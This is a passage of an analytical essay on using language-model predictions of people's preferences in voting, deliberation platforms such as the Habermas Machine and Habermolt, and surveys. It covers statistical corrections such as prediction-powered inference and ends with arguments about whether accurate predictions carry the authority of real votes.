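A's supporters rank A and B next to each other, so the predictions swap them for 17 percent of those voters. The other voters rank B first and A last, so the predictions almost never swap them. The errors are therefore lopsided, as in the 52–48 example, even though the noise has the same strength for everyone. A beats every other option by 55 to 45 on the true rankings and so wins under any rule based on pairwise majorities, but B wins on the predicted rankings.

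The Borda count is much less sensitive because swapping two neighbors in a ranking changes each one's score by only one point, whereas in a pairwise majority vote it moves a whole vote from one side to the other. But the Borda count elects B even on the true rankings, so switching to it doesn't help someone who thinks A should win because most people prefer A to each alternative. The theorem is about whether wrong predictions change the Borda winner and doesn't establish that the Borda winner should win.

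### Errors that are not random

The theorem requires errors to be independent across voters. Kahng and colleagues justify the Mallows model on the grounds that their algorithm learns from pairwise comparisons, so its mistakes are about pairs. In their simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count rarely reversed options with clearly different scores. But they generated the prediction errors from the Mallows model, so the results cannot show whether real errors follow it.

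There is good reason to doubt that they do. All the food models use the same seven features. If voters also care about something those features leave out, such as whether an organization can store fresh food, the predictions will rank well-equipped organizations too low for nearly every voter. Lowering an organization by three places in every ranking lowers its average Borda score by three points. This error does not shrink as the number of voters grows, and neither did the nonresponse error that made so many polls wrong in the same direction. With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, so the lopsided errors in the 52–48 example change its result too.

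The Mallows model also applies the same amount of noise to every voter, while language models often predict some groups better than others. Suppose two groups of equal size vote on a proposal that 60 percent of the first and 35 percent of the second support. True support is 47.5 percent, so the proposal should fail. If a model gets a random 5 percent of people wrong in the first group and a random 30 percent wrong in the second, it predicts 59 percent support in the first and 44 percent in the second. Predicted support overall is 51.5 percent, so the proposal passes. The errors are random within each group, but they misclassify a larger share of opponents than of supporters.

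*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of shared errors in a system that people use. Habermolt is a public website where AI agents join discussions on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can later write opinions from those notes while the user is away. Low and colleagues used a text-comparison model to score how similar the opinions within a discussion were, where 1 means the model treats them as identical. Opinions that agents wrote from notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747.

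If the agents' mistakes were independent, their opinions would probably be more varied than the users' real views. The extra similarity suggests that the underlying models add some of their own bias to every agent's opinion. This is weak evidence, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the users interviewed may differ from other users. It still counts against assuming that the errors will average out.

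### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that writes a statement for a group to endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system then applies a voting rule to these predicted rankings to choose which drafts the members see.

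The rule is the Schulze method, which Kahng and colleagues list among the rules based on pairwise majorities. If one statement would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote, the Schulze method selects it. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues report in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the Habermas Machine drafts 16 statements, keeps the winner on the predicted rankings, and repeats this until it has four. The members then rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method picks the winner from their real rankings. Revel and Pénigaud give a slightly different account in *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), in which the four are the top statements from a single predicted election. In both accounts, the machine uses predicted rankings in the way Kahng and colleagues warn about, but the members make the final choice.

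When participants vote, they can correct a mistake about the order of the four statements, but they cannot bring back a statement that the predictions eliminated. Such mistakes may be common in a group of five, where random errors have little chance to cancel out. Suppose three members prefer one statement, two prefer another, and the model predicts each member's preference correctly 80 percent of the time. The predicted majority is then wrong 35 percent of the time. It is wrong 15 percent of the time if four members prefer the same statement, and 6 percent if all five do. Neither of Kahng's theorems helps much here, since both describe large numbers of voters.

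A wrong prediction probably does only modest damage when the drafts are similar, because the group loses little by getting its second choice. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, so the system as a whole works reasonably well. But we cannot tell from that result whether the predicted elections picked the drafts that members would have picked themselves.

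Replacing the Schulze method with the Borda count would cause another problem. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which near-identical drafts do not affect one another's chances, since a language model produces many of them. The Borda count lacks this property. If 55 percent of voters prefer A to B, A wins. But if we add a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B, B's average score rises to 1.45 and A's to only 1.10, so B wins even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

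Chooi and colleagues object instead that the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override a minority. They imagine 99 neutral draft statements that voters find interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins. They propose giving groups veto power in proportion to their size, so that 30 percent of voters could block a statement if they all rank it below at least 70 percent of the alternatives. With this veto, the result would depend less on which side of 50 percent a prediction falls, but the minority's protection would depend on accurate predictions of what it dislikes.

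A forerunner of the Habermas Machine had a similar problem. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes a system that predicts how strongly each member would agree with a statement and then combines the scores. It can maximize the average, the lowest score or something in between. Maximizing the lowest score protects the least satisfied member, but it also makes the choice depend on a single prediction for each statement. Suppose all five members would score one statement 70, while four would score another 80 and the fifth would score it 60. The rule should choose the first statement because its lowest score is higher. But if each prediction has a random error of about 10 points, the lowest predicted score averages about 58 for both statements, so the rule chooses between them almost at random.

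In Habermolt, agents write the candidate statements and rank them, and the Schulze method selects the winner from those rankings alone, with no final human vote. When someone adds a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking, where it stays until the agent next updates that ranking. Users can correct anything their agent has done, but only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a Habermolt agent had ever revised one.

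Low and colleagues also compared the Schulze winner with the winner of a Bradley–Terry tally on the same rankings from 10 discussions. When every voter ranks every option, a Bradley–Terry tally puts the options in the same order as the Borda count, so this in effect compared Schulze with Borda. Two language models judged whether each winner represented the agents better than a statement that a model had written directly from the opinions. The Schulze winners beat that statement in 62 and 93 percent of clear judgments, and the Bradley–Terry winners in 57 and 88 percent. The choice of rule seems to have mattered little. But the judges relied on the agents' notes and opinions, so they could not detect when an agent had misunderstood its user.

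### Missing votes on Polis, Remesh and Make.org

On consultation platforms, participants cast some real votes and a model predicts the rest, a task known as preference inference. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement, then uses the completed table to sort participants into opinion groups. In a table as sparse as the one from the Anthropic consultation, averages would fill at least 86 percent of the cells. Filling blanks this way leaves each statement's average unchanged but makes participants look more alike than they are, especially those who voted on few statements. Remesh predicts missing votes using a language model's representation of each statement's wording and patterns learned from the votes. The United Nations has used Remesh in peace-building, and Taiwan used Polis when it wrote its rules for Uber, so the completed tables can influence important decisions.

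*Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tests whether completed tables preserve what a consultation found. Of its 14 consultations, seven came from Polis, three from Remesh and four from Make.org, which operates mainly in Europe. The smallest had 126 participants, and the largest, on the future of Europe, had 54,421 participants writing in 22 languages. They cast 892,273 votes on 4,366 proposals, which fills about 0.4 percent of the table. A German consultation on taxes had only 25 proposals, and participants filled more than half of its table.

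In each consultation, Lequeu and colleagues trained models on a random 70 percent of the agree and disagree votes, tuned them on 15 percent and tested them on the remaining 15 percent. Some models predicted a person's vote from the votes of people who had voted similarly, and others from the person's own vote on the most similarly worded proposal. The researchers also tested a version of Remesh's method and a neural network that treats the votes as links between people and proposals. In three consultations, they added a language model that received each person's earlier votes. They did not test Polis's averages.

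Lequeu and colleagues measured accuracy by averaging the percentage of agree votes and the percentage of disagree votes that a model got right. By this measure, the lopsided model in the 52–48 example scores 94 even though it reverses the result, while the model with random errors scores 80. They therefore added three measures of what happens to the group as a whole.

The approval-rate hit ratio is the share of proposals whose support in the completed table falls within the 95 percent sampling-error range for their true support. For example, if 40 of 50 voters approved a proposal, that range is 67 to 89 percent.

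Consensus distortion measures errors in predicted support within groups, such as people with the same politics. For each proposal, Lequeu and colleagues found the group whose predicted support was furthest from its actual support among the hidden votes, then averaged these largest errors over all proposals. A model that predicts 50 percent support in two groups with opposite views may be equally accurate for both, but its predictions don't show that the groups disagree.

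Community stability measures whether people who voted alike stay grouped together. Lequeu and colleagues grouped participants with at least 10 votes twice, first by the votes they had cast and then by the completed table. A score of 100 means the two groupings are identical, and 0 means they match no better than chance.

| Measure | Ideal score | Best result | Variation in the measure explained by accuracy |
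|---|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate hit ratio | about 95% | never above 95% in any consultation | 5% |
| Consensus distortion, by politics | 0 points | 21.7 points on average | 13% |
| Community stability | 100 | 22.9 on average | 14% |

Accuracy barely predicted performance on the other measures. The neural network was the most accurate model, but it ranked fifth on the approval-rate hit ratio and on community stability, and sixth on consensus distortion. Matching proposals by wording was less accurate and preserved opinion groups worst of all, but it did well on approval rates and group support. The version of Remesh's method offered the best compromise. No model met the researchers' standard for democratic use. Giving the models more votes per person improved accuracy and reduced consensus distortion, but they did about as badly as before on approval rates and opinion groups.

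These results are good evidence that accuracy is not enough, but the scores need some caution. Even a perfect model should score only about 95 percent on the approval-rate hit ratio, so a score slightly below that would not be alarming. Consensus distortion depends on very few votes in some consultations. Two of the three that recorded participants' politics had fewer than one hidden vote per proposal on average, and when a group has only one or two hidden votes on a proposal, a single wrong prediction changes its support by 100 or 50 points. The 21.7-point figure probably includes many ordinary mistakes about individuals. Low community stability may also mean that the original groups were unreliable, since they too came from a sparse table.

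A larger problem is that the hidden votes were a random sample of the votes people had cast, and the missing votes a platform needs to predict may be quite different. Participants can skip proposals that do not interest them, some leave early, and Polis uses an algorithm to choose which statements each person sees. A model may therefore be less accurate on the missing votes than it was in the test.

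The same problem can give a good model a bad score. Suppose participants split into two equal opinion groups, and 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other would approve a proposal. True support is 60 percent. If 90 of the proposal's 100 votes come from the more favorable group, measured support is 84 percent, with a range of 76 to 90. A model that correctly completes the table will show roughly 60 percent support and count as a failure. The approval-rate hit ratio is therefore higher for models that match the votes cast, even when those votes are unrepresentative. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to ask participants about a random selection of the proposals they had not voted on.

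### Choosing questions instead of guessing answers

In *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) instead leave most missing votes blank and choose which comments to show each new participant, so that the real votes are enough to make a fair selection. In the Polis consultation on Uber in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments and each voted on 10.6 of them on average. The aim is usually to show decision makers only a handful of such comments. If the platform picks those with the highest approval, a group of 51 percent who agree with one another can fill the whole list and leave the other 49 percent unrepresented.

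To prevent this, they use a standard called justified representation. When a platform selects k statements, a group containing at least 1/k of the participants is large enough to deserve one if its members all approve the same statement. The standard requires at least one member of every such group to approve a selected statement. With 10 selected statements and 1,000 participants, this applies to any group of at least 100 people who all approve the same statement.

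Approval rates alone are not enough to meet this standard. Suppose half of the participants approve only statement 1, the other half approve both statements 2 and 3, and the platform can select two. Each statement has 50 percent approval, but a fair list must include statement 1. The platform can learn this only if the same people vote on more than one of the three. Halpern and colleagues proved that, for some list sizes, if a method fixes its questions in advance, the number of participants it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements.

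Their own method adapts to the votes as they come in. It starts with a provisional list and shows each new participant that list along with some other statements. It then estimates how much each of the other statements would add to the list, giving more weight to people who approve few of the listed statements. An approval counts fully if the person approves nothing on the list, half if they approve one listed statement, a third if they approve two, and so on. If a statement would add enough, it replaces the listed statement whose removal would lose the least value, and the process repeats.

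Under the theorem's formula, the resulting guarantee could require up to 4.3 billion participants to choose 5 statements out of 197 with 95 percent certainty, if each person casts 20 votes. That figure covers the worst possible pattern of opinions, and a more efficient version of the method did well with far fewer people. In simulations based on 13 Polis consultations, with 87 to 1,000 participants casting 20 votes each, it met the paper's fairness standard in 83 percent of cases and came within a quarter of it in the rest. Selecting the most approved statements met the standard in only 62 percent of cases, even though that method had access to every vote.

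For these simulations, Halpern and colleagues used a statistical model to predict how participants would have voted on statements they never saw. The model may have made opinions more regular than they are, and so made the task easier. A platform that uses the method during a consultation needs no predicted votes. The researchers also considered filling in the missing votes with predictions and then applying a fair selection rule, but thought this was unlikely to provide a comparable guarantee.

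A platform using the method would need to control which statements people see and close submissions early enough for participants to vote on the last statements. The guarantee also assumes that each new participant is a random draw from the group the list should represent. In a consultation open to anyone, that group is the people who choose to take part, and their views may differ from the wider public's.

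## Correcting predictions with a small number of real answers

In the 52–48 example, a model predicted 94 percent of people's opinions correctly but estimated support for a proposal at 47.8 percent when it was 52 percent. A project can measure and correct for such an error if it can ask a few hundred people.

Suppose the project asks 400 people drawn at random, and 220 of them (55 percent) say yes, which by chance is slightly higher than the share in the whole population. The model had predicted a yes from about 202 of the 400 (50.5 percent), so its predictions for them were 4.5 points too low on average. Adding 4.5 points to the 47.8 percent it predicts for the whole population gives 52.3 percent, which is closer to the true share than the estimate from the model or the survey alone.

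The calculation deals with two errors. The model wrongly predicts a no more often than it wrongly predicts a yes, and the gap between answers and predictions measures that error. The sample also has too many supporters, but this hardly affects the gap. The model predicts a yes from most of the extra supporters, so they raise the share of yeses in the answers and in the predictions by nearly the same amount.

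*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to medians and regression coefficients. For a simple average, the method is the same as the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already used.

### The estimator and its variance

Let f(x) be the model's prediction for a person with traits x, and y the person's answer. The project has predictions for N people and asks a separate random sample of n people from the same population:

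estimate = (1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

The first sum runs over the N people and the second over the n who answered. Over many samples, the average prediction is the same in both groups, so the predictions cancel and leave the population's average answer. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how poor the model is. If the model predicted yes for everyone, the first term in the example would be 100 percent, the gap would be −45 points, and the result would be 55 percent, the same as the survey result.

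The correction requires a random sample. If supporters are more willing to answer, the corrected estimate will be too high. The model also must not have been trained on the answers used for the correction, because its errors on those people would then tend to be smaller than its errors on everyone else.

The variance of the estimate is Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n, while the variance of the survey's own average is Var(y)/n. When N is very large, the first term is negligible, and the correction helps if the gaps (y − f) vary less than the answers. A bad model can make the estimate noisier than the survey's average, though still unbiased. For example, if the model's prediction for each person were a coin flip on an evenly split question, the gaps would have a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, twice that of the answers.

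Giving the predictions a weight λ solves this:

estimate = average answer + λ × (average prediction for the N people − average prediction for those asked)

With a very large N, the variance is [Var(y) − 2λCov(y, f) + λ²Var(f)]/n. It is lowest when λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f), where it equals:

Var(y) × (1 − ρ²)/n

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) uses this result to plan studies. Combining n real answers with predictions gives an effective sample size of n/(1 − ρ²), meaning the estimate is as precise as one from that many real answers alone. The last column of the table shows how often a model has to be right to reach each correlation on an evenly split yes-or-no question, if it is equally accurate for both sides.

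| Correlation | What 400 answers are worth | Margin of error | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 4.9 points | 50% |
| 0.25 | 427 | 4.7 points | 62.5% |
| 0.5 | 533 | 4.2 points | 75% |
| 0.8 | 1,111 | 2.9 points | 90% |

Few models will reach the correlation in the last row. If people give an answer other than their settled view 11 percent of the time, even a model that predicted every settled view correctly would have a correlation of 0.78 with their answers. High correlations are even harder to reach on lopsided questions. When 85 percent of people agree with a rule, a model that correctly classifies 75 percent of supporters and 75 percent of opponents has a correlation of 0.38, and 400 answers combined with its predictions are as precise as 468 answers alone. A model that predicted agreement for everyone would be right more often but would not make the estimate more precise.

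The gain also shrinks when there are few answers to predict. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, a project might ask 400 of them a question and predict the answers of the other 600. At a correlation of 0.8, the 400 answers give as precise an estimate as about 650 answers would without predictions, not 1,111.

Close decisions can remain uncertain even after correction. In the 52–48 example, the model's predictions have a correlation of 0.88 with people's real answers, so correcting them with 400 real answers gives about the same precision as asking almost 1,800 people. The margin of error is still 2.3 points, which is more than the proposal's 2-point lead over the halfway mark.

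### How much the predictions have added

In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tested the method on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 questions from a national health survey. They used traits such as age, education, occupation and income to predict answers for more than 3 million people in a census survey. Models trained on earlier years' answers increased the effective sample size by an average of 7.5 percent for opinions and 12.2 percent for health. The best language models increased it by 2.8 percent for opinions and 2.6 percent for health.

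For a survey of 400 people, those gains on opinion questions are equivalent to adding about 30 interviews when the predictions come from the trained models, and 11 when they come from a language model. A gain of 7.5 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26. Gains were much larger for some questions, including 21 to 23 percent for marijuana legalization and home ownership, because traits in the census survey predict those answers fairly well.

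Language models have an advantage when a question is new. On self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers, without training on any answers from the survey. A conventional model needed roughly 1,000 answers to match that and reached only 0.33 with 100. Health is easy for both to predict, though, because it depends so much on age.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used 100 real answers to each of three questions: how many calories people ate, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. It compared four ways of generating answers with small language models. Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true value, depending on the method. With correction and the best weight, they were off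 by 3 to 5 percent.

Most of that improvement came from the 100 answers rather than from combining them with the model. The best weights for the predictions averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the corrected estimates were close to the plain average of the real answers. The gain in effective sample size averaged between 1 and 7 percent across methods and never exceeded about 14 percent. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the predictions full weight, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 answers alone.

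They also tested how to divide 1,000 real answers about diet between fine-tuning the model and correcting its predictions. The error was lowest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. It averaged about 1.2 percent when 200 or fewer answers went to fine-tuning, and 3 percent when 600 or more did.

A project that only wants the average should also consider skipping fine-tuning and using all 1,000 answers directly. If it uses 200 for fine-tuning, the other 800 have to be worth more than 1,000, which requires a correlation above 0.45 and a gain of at least 25 percent. None of the methods in the main comparison came close. Fine-tuning makes more sense with answers from past surveys, which cost nothing extra, or when the project needs a model for follow-up questions.

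### Groups need their own answers

Suppose a rule needs majority support in both halves of a population. True support is 45 percent in one half and 65 percent in the other, but a model predicts 55 percent in both.

| | First half | Second half | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| Model's prediction | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Average gap | −10 points | +10 points | 0 points |
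| After one overall correction | 55% | 55% | 55% |

The model's predictions are 10 points too high in the first half of the population and 10 too low in the second, so the overall correction is zero. The rule passes, although most people in the first half oppose it. More real answers would only confirm that the population average is right, so the project has to calculate the gap between predicted and real answers separately in each half.

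Splitting the sample makes each correction less certain. With 200 people in each half, the margin of error is 6.9 points without the model, and 6.0 with it if its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers. Getting the margin down to 5 points in each of ten groups would take about 3,800 answers without the model, or 2,900 with it at the same correlation. Partial pooling could make the corrections more stable, but less accurate for groups where the model is unusually wrong.

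The correlation also has to hold within the group being estimated. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans support a policy, and a model predicts those rates for every member of each party. In a population split evenly between the parties, the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers, so 400 answers combined with the predictions give an estimate about as precise as 535 answers alone. But within each party every prediction is the same, so the correlation is zero. With answers from 200 Democrats, the predictions don't make the estimate of Democrats' views any more precise.

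Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet predictions and checked the error in seven groups. The error fell in six, including men, for whom it dropped from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent for women.

### Learning from other questions

Prediction-powered inference requires real answers to the question being studied. Calibration instead compares a model's predictions with real results on other questions and uses the pattern of errors to adjust its predictions for a new one. For example, if a model predicts 90 percent whenever the true figure is about 75, the project can lower its other predictions of 90.

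*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of correction with 15 language models and 92 questions from three surveys. The researchers fitted a regression to estimate the real share for each answer option from the predicted share, then tested it on questions left out of the fitting. Scores rose by an average of about 16 points on a scale where 100 means the predicted and real distributions are identical.

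Much of this gain came from correcting predictions that had been obtained by a poor method. Calibration raised the average score of the five main models from about 64 to 85 when the researchers had the models choose single answers a few times, but only from about 80 to 85 when they asked the same models for percentages directly. Between 1 and 10 examples were often enough, but each example was the full distribution of one group's answers to one question, which requires a real survey.

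Calibration also helped some groups and hurt others. For models asked for percentages, the average score rose from 80.6 to 89.4 for Western Africa and fell from 86.2 to 84.1 for Northern Europe, where the predictions had been better before calibration.

In *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, Jiang and Liu (2026) asked a language model each question several times and gave all its answers to a second model that learned to correct them. This reduced error by up to 58 percent for population averages, but by only 24 and 27 percent for individual answers in two opinion surveys.

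*Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2026) weights simulated respondents instead of adjusting their predictions. It first generates up to 300 varied characters for a language model to play and has each one answer a survey. A regression then gives each character a weight, often zero, so that their combined answers match the real results on most of the questions. The method holds out the remaining questions to test whether the weighted answers match the public's on those too.

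On 14 Pew surveys, the mean squared error on those test questions was 0.014, compared with 0.026 for characters generated by a simpler prompt. The typical error in the share choosing an answer was about 12 percentage points, compared with 16. The weights were essential, since a plain average of the characters' answers more than doubled the mean squared error on one survey. Each survey cost about $0.80 in model fees, not counting the cost of the real survey that supplied the results to match.

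An error of 12 points is too large for most decisions about a cutoff. The method's mean squared error was also higher for Hong Kong (0.024) than for the United States or Britain (about 0.015). The errors were largest on questions where Hong Kong and American opinion differed most. The weights also provide no estimates for groups, because the characters don't stand for particular kinds of people.

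All these methods assume that the model's errors on a new question resemble its errors on earlier ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) makes the assumption explicit. It judges a language model's estimates of ratings from 2020 by the model's errors on 33 ratings from a 2016 US election survey, in which people scored their feelings from 0 to 100. The assumption is reasonable when the old and new questions are much alike. A model's errors on questions about politicians are less informative about its errors on questions about how people want a chatbot to behave.

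### How many respondents a model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a model's errors on past questions to estimate how many human respondents the model is worth. Adding synthetic answers narrows the error range without reducing the model's bias. They therefore look for the largest number of synthetic answers at which the ranges still contain the truth on about 95 percent of questions, then adjust that number for extra width built into the ranges.

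GPT-4o's predictions on 385 US opinion questions were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split question. For predicting how schoolchildren would do on mathematics questions, the figure was not much above 20 people for any model. These are older models, and newer ones may score higher.

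Counting the model's estimate as 58 extra respondents in a survey of 400 can make the result less accurate. The estimate then gets a weight of 58/458, or about 0.13. If the model's error is typical for a sample of 58, the combined error falls from 2.5 points to 2.3. But if the model is 20 points off on this question, it adds a bias of 2.5 points, and the combined error rises to 3.3. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) studies how many synthetic answers a project can add, and at what weight, before its error ranges become unreliable.

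Prediction-powered inference avoids that risk by ignoring the model's estimate of the overall average and using only its predictions of how people's answers differ. This is why a language model alone can be as accurate as a survey of 58 people, but improve a survey of 400 only as much as adding about 11 respondents would.

### Adding predictions without correcting them

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) simply added predictions to real answers. Augmented democracy is the idea that software agents could express citizens' preferences on many separate policies, not just on which candidate to elect. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The 67 policies came from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro.

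Gudiño and colleagues fine-tuned six language models on the choices of a random sample of participants. The models then predicted the choices of some of the other participants from traits such as age, education and political orientation. The researchers pooled the real and predicted choices, calculated how often each policy won, and compared these win rates with those from all 267 participants.

With a 5 percent sample, or about 13 people, the squared correlation between the two sets of win rates was roughly 0.30 using real choices alone and 0.75 with predictions added. With a 25 percent sample, adding predictions raised it by 0.07 to 0.10. Predictions were useful for samples smaller than about 30 percent.

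The reason is the trade-off between bias and variance. Thirteen people made about 430 choices, so each policy appeared only about 13 times, and its win rate would typically be off by 14 points by chance. Predictions that are wrong by less than that can improve the ranking even if they are biased. With half the participants, each policy appeared about 130 times and the random error was about 4 points, which leaves much less for predictions to improve. Correcting each policy separately would not have helped with 13 people, because each correction would have relied on the same 13 or so choices.

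Uncorrected predictions were therefore a good choice for a rough ranking from a very small sample. But a squared correlation does not show whether the predicted levels were right, and the 267 volunteers did not represent Brazil. All six models also predicted liberal and college-educated participants more accurately than others. Without a correction, a project could not detect the resulting errors.

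### Deciding whether to use a model for a question

A project could use the following procedure for each question:

1. Write down the decision rule before asking anyone, including the cutoff and every group whose support it requires.
2. Fix the model and the prompt, and record predictions for a large set of people who represent the population.
3. Put the exact question to a random sample in each group. A first round of 100 people per group will usually reveal an error well above 10 points and estimate the correlation to within about 0.2. There is no universal minimum, as *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) points out, because the number depends on the response rate, the group and how much answers vary.
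4. Calculate the correction, correlation and margin of error separately in each group. If the correlation is close to zero, leave the model out and use the answers alone.
5. Compare the whole range with the cutoff. If it lies entirely on one side, the estimate is good enough for this decision. If it doesn't, ask more people in that group.

Suppose a rule needs 85 percent agreement in every group. After 100 interviews in one group, the corrected estimate is 89 percent, and the correlation between the model's predictions and the real answers is 0.4. The uncertainty range is about 83 to 95 percent, so the project can't yet tell whether the rule passes in that group. If the estimate stayed at 89 percent, it would take about 200 interviews to raise the lower end to 85 percent, compared with about 235 without the model. Saving about 35 interviews may or may not justify building the model.

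When a project can't ask anyone, it has to judge the model's prediction by its errors on similar questions. If the project has results for 39 earlier questions and the new one is no different in kind, there is a 95 percent chance that the new error lies between the smallest and largest of the earlier ones. If those errors range from 15 points too low to 15 points too high, the project should use the prediction only for decisions that a 15-point error would not change. A prediction that 89 percent of people agree with a rule would be enough to conclude that most people do, but not that at least 85 percent do.

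## Whether an accurate prediction has the authority of an answer

Suppose a model passed every check and was never wrong. The argument for using its predictions in place of people's answers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Consulting people matters because it reveals what they want.
2. An accurate prediction reveals the same thing.
3. So an accurate prediction will do.

The conclusion follows only if the first premise means that consulting people matters solely for what it reveals. If asking people also does something else, such as giving a decision its authority, even a perfectly accurate prediction might not do the same.

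### A referendum that nobody holds

In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. A simpler hypothetical case has no interview. A country of 10 million voters plans a referendum on lowering the voting age. In the last twenty referendums, a model predicted every ballot correctly, in sealed forecasts that officials opened after the count. It now predicts 53 percent in favor, so the government cancels the vote and changes the law.

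The second premise is open to doubt even though we assume the model is accurate. A referendum normally follows a campaign, and the model's twenty correct predictions were of how people would vote after one. If the government cancels the vote before the campaign starts, the 53 percent is a prediction of views that many voters would have formed during the campaign but never did. A poll on the day of the cancellation might find 45 percent in favor. Revel and Pénigaud point out that secret and public voting can also give different results, and it is unclear which result is the real will of the people. Someone therefore has to choose which procedure's result the model should predict, and that choice can decide the outcome.

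The model's record would also go out of date. After ten years of canceled referendums, nobody would know whether the model was still accurate. The government could hold a real vote on one in ten questions, chosen by lottery, but then the government would still depend on asking people.

The first premise is harder to defend. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, list six values that democratic procedures serve: equality, authorization, participation, conciliation between opponents, the transformation of preferences, and collective intelligence. Knowing what people want helps with several of these but isn't enough for any of them. When they discuss AI proxies for voters, they assume the proxies work well, so most of their objections also apply to the canceled referendum.

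### Authorization

Someone who knows that his neighbor would lend him her car still has to ask before taking it. Her yes is evidence of what she wants, but it also gives him permission he did not have before. A vote does both too. Lazar and Manuali argue that citizens' equal control over decisions is part of what authorizes officials to act on their behalf and makes officials accountable.

The best reply is that voters could hold one real referendum authorizing the model to settle later questions, much as they elect a parliament and then live with laws they never voted on. This answers much of the objection, provided that voters understand what they are agreeing to and can take it back. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that the first condition can be met. They argue that everyone has to be able to see how power changes hands, and that "one person, one vote" meets this standard while a language model's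 processing does not.

Many voters could not explain how their country turns votes into seats, so the standard may be too strict. But the losing side in a referendum can ask for the ballots to be recounted. Rerunning the model on the same data would produce the same prediction or a slightly different one, and neither would show the losers that they had lost. Lazar and Manuali add that people would have a reason to tamper with the model when the stakes are high.

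The objection is much weaker when a consultation only gives advice. Anthropic and OpenAI kept the final decision when they asked the public about chatbot behavior. Lazar and Manuali think equality and authorization matter far less for a chatbot's conversational norms than for the state's coercive power, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. The first premise is close to true for such consultations. But a company that then says the public chose its rules is claiming authorization, and it would need real votes to support that claim.

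### Forming a view

People often work out what they think only when someone asks them or they have to defend an answer. A model that predicts their starting positions misses later changes of mind, such as those in the Google DeepMind budget experiment.

A defender of modeled estimates can reply that a better model would predict the positions people reach after discussion. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is a precedent. A representative sample learns about an issue, discusses it in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. The result is an estimate of what the whole public would think if everyone had the same opportunity, which most people never get. If that estimate is worth having, an equally accurate one from a model should be too.

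An accurate prediction of what people would think after deliberating would be useful information. But participants in a deliberative poll have actually changed their minds, and they can explain why to everyone else. If a government cancels a referendum and enacts the predicted result, citizens get a law without having heard the arguments or considered the reasons for it. Lazar and Manuali also value the exchange of views because having to see an issue from their opponents' side makes people more willing to compromise. Political argument sometimes produces new options, which a prediction of how people would vote on the existing ones cannot do.

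How much is lost depends on what the prediction replaces. A citizens' assembly that meets over several weekends gives people time to form a view together. Respondents to a five-minute online survey meet nobody and hear no arguments, so this objection hardly applies to predicting their answers.

### Contesting a prediction

A citizen who reads that she is going to vote yes can vote no just to prove the model wrong, so no model is guaranteed to predict everyone correctly if people see its predictions before they vote. The government could keep the predictions secret, but then nobody could correct a mistake. If it instead published them and let people override their own, it would be holding a vote in which the model's predictions are counted for those who stay silent.

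The second arrangement is easier to defend, but it relies on people checking, and few users of the Habermolt website have ever revised an opinion their AI agent submitted. An agent can enter discussions on a schedule, without its user knowing about most of them. Once a week the platform emails each user one of their agent's recent actions, usually the one a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Users who never revised anything may have been satisfied or may not have looked, and the platform's records don't show which.

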